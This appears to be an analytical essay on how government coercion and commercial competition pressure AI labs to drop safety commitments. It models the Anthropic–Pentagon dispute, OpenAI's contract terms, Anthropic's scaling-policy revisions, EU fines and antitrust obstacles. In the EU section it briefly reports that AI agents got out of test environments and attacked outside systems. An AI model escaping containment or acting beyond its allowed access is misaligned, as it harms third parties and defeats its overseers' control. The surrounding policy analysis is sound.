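A lab can build its next data center in another country, but its safety commitments stay within its own government's reach. These are public or contractual promises to limit what customers do with its models, or when it trains and releases them. Keeping them costs money, because the lab turns down some sales, pays for testing and security, and holds back products. In exchange it earns the trust of staff, customers and regulators, but it can't recover the money if it later drops a commitment. A government that wants a commitment dropped can therefore hold up the lab, much as the publisher held up the owner of the installed press.

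### When a lab gives in

Let V be what the promise is still worth to the lab, p the chance that the state will retaliate if the lab keeps it, and D the damage that retaliation would do. The lab keeps the promise as long as

V > p × D.

Suppose keeping a safety commitment is worth $5 billion to a lab, and retaliation for keeping it would cost the lab $40 billion (both figures are invented). The lab gives in once the probability of retaliation passes 12.5%, so officials can get their way with a threat they would probably not carry out. The lab's comparison leaves out what it has already spent on the commitment and what the commitment is worth to everyone else. Even if the public gained $50 billion from the commitment, the lab would drop it to avoid an expected loss of a little over $5 billion.

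Giving in may also invite the next demand. If F is the expected cost of the extra demands that follow a concession, the lab holds out as long as

V + F > p × D.

Suppose officials would make a similar demand in 40% of later years if the lab gives in, but in only 10% if it refuses. Each concession costs $5 billion, so giving in now adds an average of $1.5 billion a year in later costs. At a discount rate of 10%, F is $15 billion, and the lab holds out until p reaches 50%. If officials would return just as often after a refusal, F is zero and the threshold falls back to 12.5%. Officials also have a reason to think about later demands. If they fail to carry out a threat, labs will take the next one less seriously, so they may punish one lab, even when doing so hurts them, to raise p for all the others.

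Labs that expect coercion will promise less. Suppose a firm promise costs $4 billion to establish and is worth $5 billion, while a vague one costs $0.5 billion and is worth $1 billion. Without political pressure, the firm promise gains $1 billion and the vague one $0.5 billion, so the lab prefers the firm one. If the lab expects a 30% chance that officials will force it to abandon whatever it promised, the firm promise loses $0.5 billion on average, while the vague one still gains $0.2 billion. The lab then chooses the vague promise even if no official has made a threat. A count of open conflicts will therefore understate the effect of political pressure, as it does for the oil companies that developed their fields slowly.

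### The terms Anthropic refused

When Amodei refused Hegseth's demand on February 26, 2026, the defense secretary had already set a deadline and specified the punishment, so the probability of punishment, p, was close to one. In the model, a lab refuses under those conditions only if the promise is worth more to it than the full damage, D, or if it expects the damage to be small. Anthropic's damage turned out to be small. If the blacklist had been costing it $5 billion of sales a year, the 27 days before a judge suspended it would have cost about $0.4 billion. Courts that act quickly reduce D, which protects promises as well as property. But Anthropic could not have known in February how the judge would rule, and its founders' convictions probably influenced the decision more than any estimate of the damage.

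The two sides were closer on substance than the punishment suggests. According to *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, from the think tank R Street Institute, the department had said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to let AI kill without human oversight. They disagreed about whether the contract would require it to keep to this. The paper also cites an Axios report that the last offer would have let the government analyze Americans' location data, web browsing and financial records. A ban on unlawful surveillance would not have prevented this, because data brokers sell much of this information and American law puts few limits on officials who buy it.

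Hours after Anthropic's expulsion, OpenAI announced its own agreement. It published the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added to them on March 2, after critics objected.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract, February 28 | Added on March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires a human | No change |
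| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Intelligence agencies | Already used Claude | Covered by the surveillance clause | The department's own agencies, such as the NSA, need a new agreement |
| Enforcement | The contract | The contract, plus filters and staff that OpenAI controls | No change |

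OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on the department's own policy, which the department can rewrite. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen its terms. The contract language OpenAI published only partly supports this. It dates the directive that requires testing of autonomous weapons, but not the "Department policy" that decides when a human must be in control. The March additions are stronger because they cover purchased data, but they prohibit only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking.

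Observers were suspicious because Hegseth had just refused to concede these points to Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes their speculation that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker, or at worst toothless. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's changing explanations that week raised further doubts about how far the company would go along with the government.

OpenAI's best defense is its means of enforcement. Anthropic's limits existed only on paper once the military had the model. OpenAI serves its models from the cloud, runs its own filters on them and has cleared engineers working alongside the department. A weaker promise that the lab can check may protect people better than a strong one it can't. But the filters would have to recognize a violation, and an analyst's request to summarize location records may look like any other request. This control also carries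 a political risk, because under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate", a company that updates its own filters on military systems could look like a supply-chain risk more easily than Anthropic did.

The March additions brought OpenAI's protections closer to those the government had denied Anthropic, but the wording still differs on both points. R Street Institute therefore goes too far when it writes that the government gave OpenAI the protections it had denied Anthropic. Still, within four days of blacklisting Anthropic over surveillance, the department agreed to a written ban on surveillance with OpenAI, so the exact words can't have been its only concern. It may have cared more about punishing a public refusal.

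The model predicts that a lab will make a vaguer promise just after seeing a rival punished, but one would expect the same from a lab that simply wanted the contract more. The March additions are better evidence for the model, because they show the effect of pressure from the other side. Within a weekend, critics, presumably including some customers and employees, made a weak promise more damaging to OpenAI, and it went back to the department for stronger terms.

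### Did the Pentagon weaken Anthropic's own policy?

On February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic dropped a different promise, which it had made since 2023, to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The Responsible Scaling Policy that contained this pledge was the first of its kind, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI.

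In the new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits itself to delaying a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has a clear lead, with no competitor about to catch up. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- All competitors with such models can make that case themselves. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

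If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily wait. It kept its existing protections. It now recommends that all developers protect their models against theft by the best-equipped states, but says it can't promise to do so alone.

The old pledge was looser than it sounded because a footnote had always contained an escape clause. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but in 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals' safeguards lagged behind, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

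The timing made many readers suspect that Pentagon pressure had caused the change. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* presented the change as following the pressure campaign, and CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN report, described it alongside Hegseth's threats. Anthropic gave other reasons. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that the motive was safety more than competition, but he argued that stopping would help nobody "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei had also spoken of "commercial pressure" in a podcast interview, which Fortune (2026) read as a hint that looser commitments were coming.

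Competition is the better explanation. The change gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for, because the policy covers catastrophic risks from the models, and Anthropic sets limits on customers' use in a separate document. Two days later, the company refused to drop the usage limits that Hegseth wanted removed. The policy is also a complete rewrite, with new procedures for public reports and outside reviewers that would have taken time to draft. The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic since the previous fall, so the dates alone can't rule out some influence, but there is no public evidence of any.

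Competition can break a promise in the same way as coercion, even if no official says anything. If a pause would cost the lab $40 billion in lost customers, and rivals are certain to take them, then the probability of the loss, p, is one, and the lab will break a promise that is worth $5 billion to it.

A board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer toward the rocks, and Kydland and Prescott's government needs binding commitments for the same reason. But the old policy did not bind Anthropic tightly. The board could change it after consulting the company's trustees, whose consent it did not need. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had passed a danger threshold,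 since passing one would bring expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest account of the constraints to a commitment that the company would not have kept. They still worry that other labs will copy the weaker promise without the new reports that came with it.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and not always in the same direction. In April it gave its trustees the right to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Another April revision added that the company may consider pausing in other situations. Under the July text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it "would strongly consider" doing so, which is much softer than its 2023 pledge. The July revision also cut the number of staff who must see the unredacted risk reports from nearly everyone to at least 200, because some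 of the contents had become too sensitive.

### Slowing down only together

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each lab with access like an employee's, common limits among labs in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. On its own, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The limits would need the other labs to take part, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without the government's support.

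Anthropic's prospectus gave buyers of its shares the same message a month later. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will host evaluators but will not slow its development unless the industry does. Its central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it warns that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. A lawyer might see that as prudence, since a company that told investors it would slow down alone would have to explain itself if it didn't.

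Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

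He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The immediate cost looks modest. If the missing model cut sales by a tenth for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about $0.8 billion, or 0.05% of its value at the share offering. The greater danger is falling permanently behind its competitors. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell a delay for safety from one caused by a shortage of computers, which is one reason to want evaluators inside the company.

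Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a lab's chief executive should not set the pace of AI development. Karpf agrees that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down. A common speed limit favors whoever is ahead, which doesn't make the proposal wrong but is a good reason for someone else to write the limit.

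### How a common rule changes the sums

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that divide their compute between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of all labs' total performance. Suppose two labs each have a performance of 100 and compete for a prize of $100 billion. If one keeps a promise to spend more on safety and its performance falls to 80, its chance of winning drops from 50% to 80/180, or 44%, which costs it $5.6 billion in expected winnings. A lab that values keeping its promise at $5 billion would therefore break it. If both labs must make the same sacrifice, each still has a 50% chance, so keeping the promise doesn't reduce either lab's expected winnings.

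The strongest case for state power over labs is that a rule binding all of them removes the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. An official who singles out one lab increases that disadvantage.

The same model gives a less obvious answer about political risk in general. A threat of expropriation makes compute more expensive, and whether that makes AI safer depends on how quickly safety gets harder as systems improve. In Jensen and colleagues' notation,

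s = k × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ),

where s is the odds that a lab avoids a disaster, Xₛ and Xₚ are its compute for safety and for performance, and k is a constant. The exponents α and β measure how well extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ how much better performance damages safety. If expensive compute makes the lab halve both kinds of spending, s changes by a factor of 0.5^(α − θβ). Take α and β as 0.5 and start from a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. With θ at 1.5 the chance rises to 91.5%, because the lab has built a weaker system that is easier to control. With θ at 0.5 it falls to 88.3%. Dearer compute therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody seems to have measured θ for real frontier models.

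Jensen and colleagues also asked what happens when a government subsidizes one lab's compute. Helping a lab that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually reduced the risk of disaster, while helping one that was only slightly more careful often increased it, apparently because the race got closer. A blacklist has the opposite effect to a subsidy, so punishing the most careful lab should do the most harm when the others are far more careless, and might do none when they are nearly as careful. These results come from numerical solutions with two labs, so they are a better guide to which factors matter than to the size of their effects.

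### Fines that back a promise

The European Union can punish labs for dropping some of their safeguards. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The EU AI Act's requirements for the most advanced models grew partly out of frameworks like Anthropic's, so the Commission can now enforce a practice that began as a voluntary promise.

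A fine of 3% of Anthropic's annual sales, at its third-quarter rate, would be about $2 billion. In the race between two labs, a lab certain to be fined that much would keep its promise, since dropping it would cost $7 billion and gain only $5.6 billion. Against a government that threatens $40 billion of damage, the same fine raises the breaking point only from 12.5% to 17.5%. The Commission's power to keep a model off the European market could matter much more than the fine. But the Act does not apply to military uses, so it does not help a lab keep a promise about weapons.

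Nobody yet knows how hard the Commission will press. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and attacked outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing because it is research.

### Whom each safeguard restrains

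Labs and lawmakers have come up with several other ways to protect safety promises, most of which work on somebody other than the government:

| Device | Whom it restrains | Whom it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Shareholders who want more profit | Directors, and the state |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Investors and, through the board, executives | Founders and employees acting together, and the state |
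| Multi-year contracts | Customers who might leave, and the lab if the contract contains the promise | The state |
| Antitrust waiver | Competition authorities and private plaintiffs | Labs that want to agree on more than safety |
| Safety law for all labs | Every lab it covers | Labs abroad, and officials with other powers |
| Court approval before a ban | Officials | A lab whose model is dangerous but has not yet done harm |

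Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who turn down a profitable contract for safety reasons therefore have a good defense if a shareholder sues. But they may also put profit first, and only shareholders can sue over that decision, so the public cannot enforce the company's safety commitments in court.

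The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic and generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. The seven founders share control of 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, and he thinks the Trust serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

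A trust might still help a lab in a dispute with the state. If Amodei needed the trustees' consent to drop a promise, threatening him would achieve less, just as a negotiator gains leverage when a committee back home must approve every concession. But the trustees would need a firm veto over the safety policy, and they don't have one, so officials who want a change can concentrate on the founders.

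Multi-year contracts help less directly. A customer committed to three years of spending is slower to leave when a defense secretary announces a boycott. If such contracts prevented a quarter of the damage in the first example, D would fall from $40 billion to $30 billion, and the lab would hold out until p reached 17%. The lab could also write its safety promise into these contracts, so that breaking it would mean paying damages to thousands of customers. Contracts with the government protect the lab less, as Anthropic found when the department demanded new terms within months of signing a two-year agreement.

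### The antitrust problem

If labs can't slow down individually, the natural solution is to agree on a pace. American antitrust law treats an agreement among competitors to hold back output as a conspiracy, whatever its motive. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for one.

On September 18, 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay on slowing down appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim looks hard to prove from public statements alone, since competitors may legally join in asking the government for a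 law that limits competition. That protection would not cover a private understanding to delay models. But even a weak suit makes lawyers nervous about safety meetings, which makes it harder for the companies to cooperate in the way Anthropic says it needs.

Subscribers pay for access to the best models, and labs that agreed to release fewer models could charge them more. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would lower the risk of prosecution without stopping private suits. A law that set the delay would address both risks, because a lab that obeyed it would not be making an agreement with its rivals.

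### What the labs want from the law

Amodei has been asking for such a law for most of the year. In June, Axios reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In an essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that legislation moves far too slowly for the technology.

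The bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, was more cautious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

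The requirement to go to court would protect a lab from unexplained orders like the one that took Anthropic's best models offline in June, if Congress also applied it to export controls. The clause is valuable to investors because it replaces an official's discretion with a hearing. But the word "imminent" is a problem. If a new model carried a 2% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $200 billion, far more than the lab could lose from a delay, yet a judge might well decide that a 2% chance is not imminent. The judge would also have to rely mostly on evidence from the lab.

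A short hold that officials could impose immediately, but that would lapse unless a court confirmed it, would address both concerns better. Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for some kinds of research. A 14-day hold on its two best models in June would have cost it at most $0.9 billion in sales, based on the earlier estimate of $64 million a day. Officials could still use repeated holds to harass a lab they disliked, so the law would have to limit how often they could impose one.

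Anthropic said the passage on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five elements for a federal law, including required risk assessments, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Under such a bill, a state could hold a lab to a stricter promise than the federal government wanted, but it could not stop the Pentagon from demanding that the lab drop that promise.
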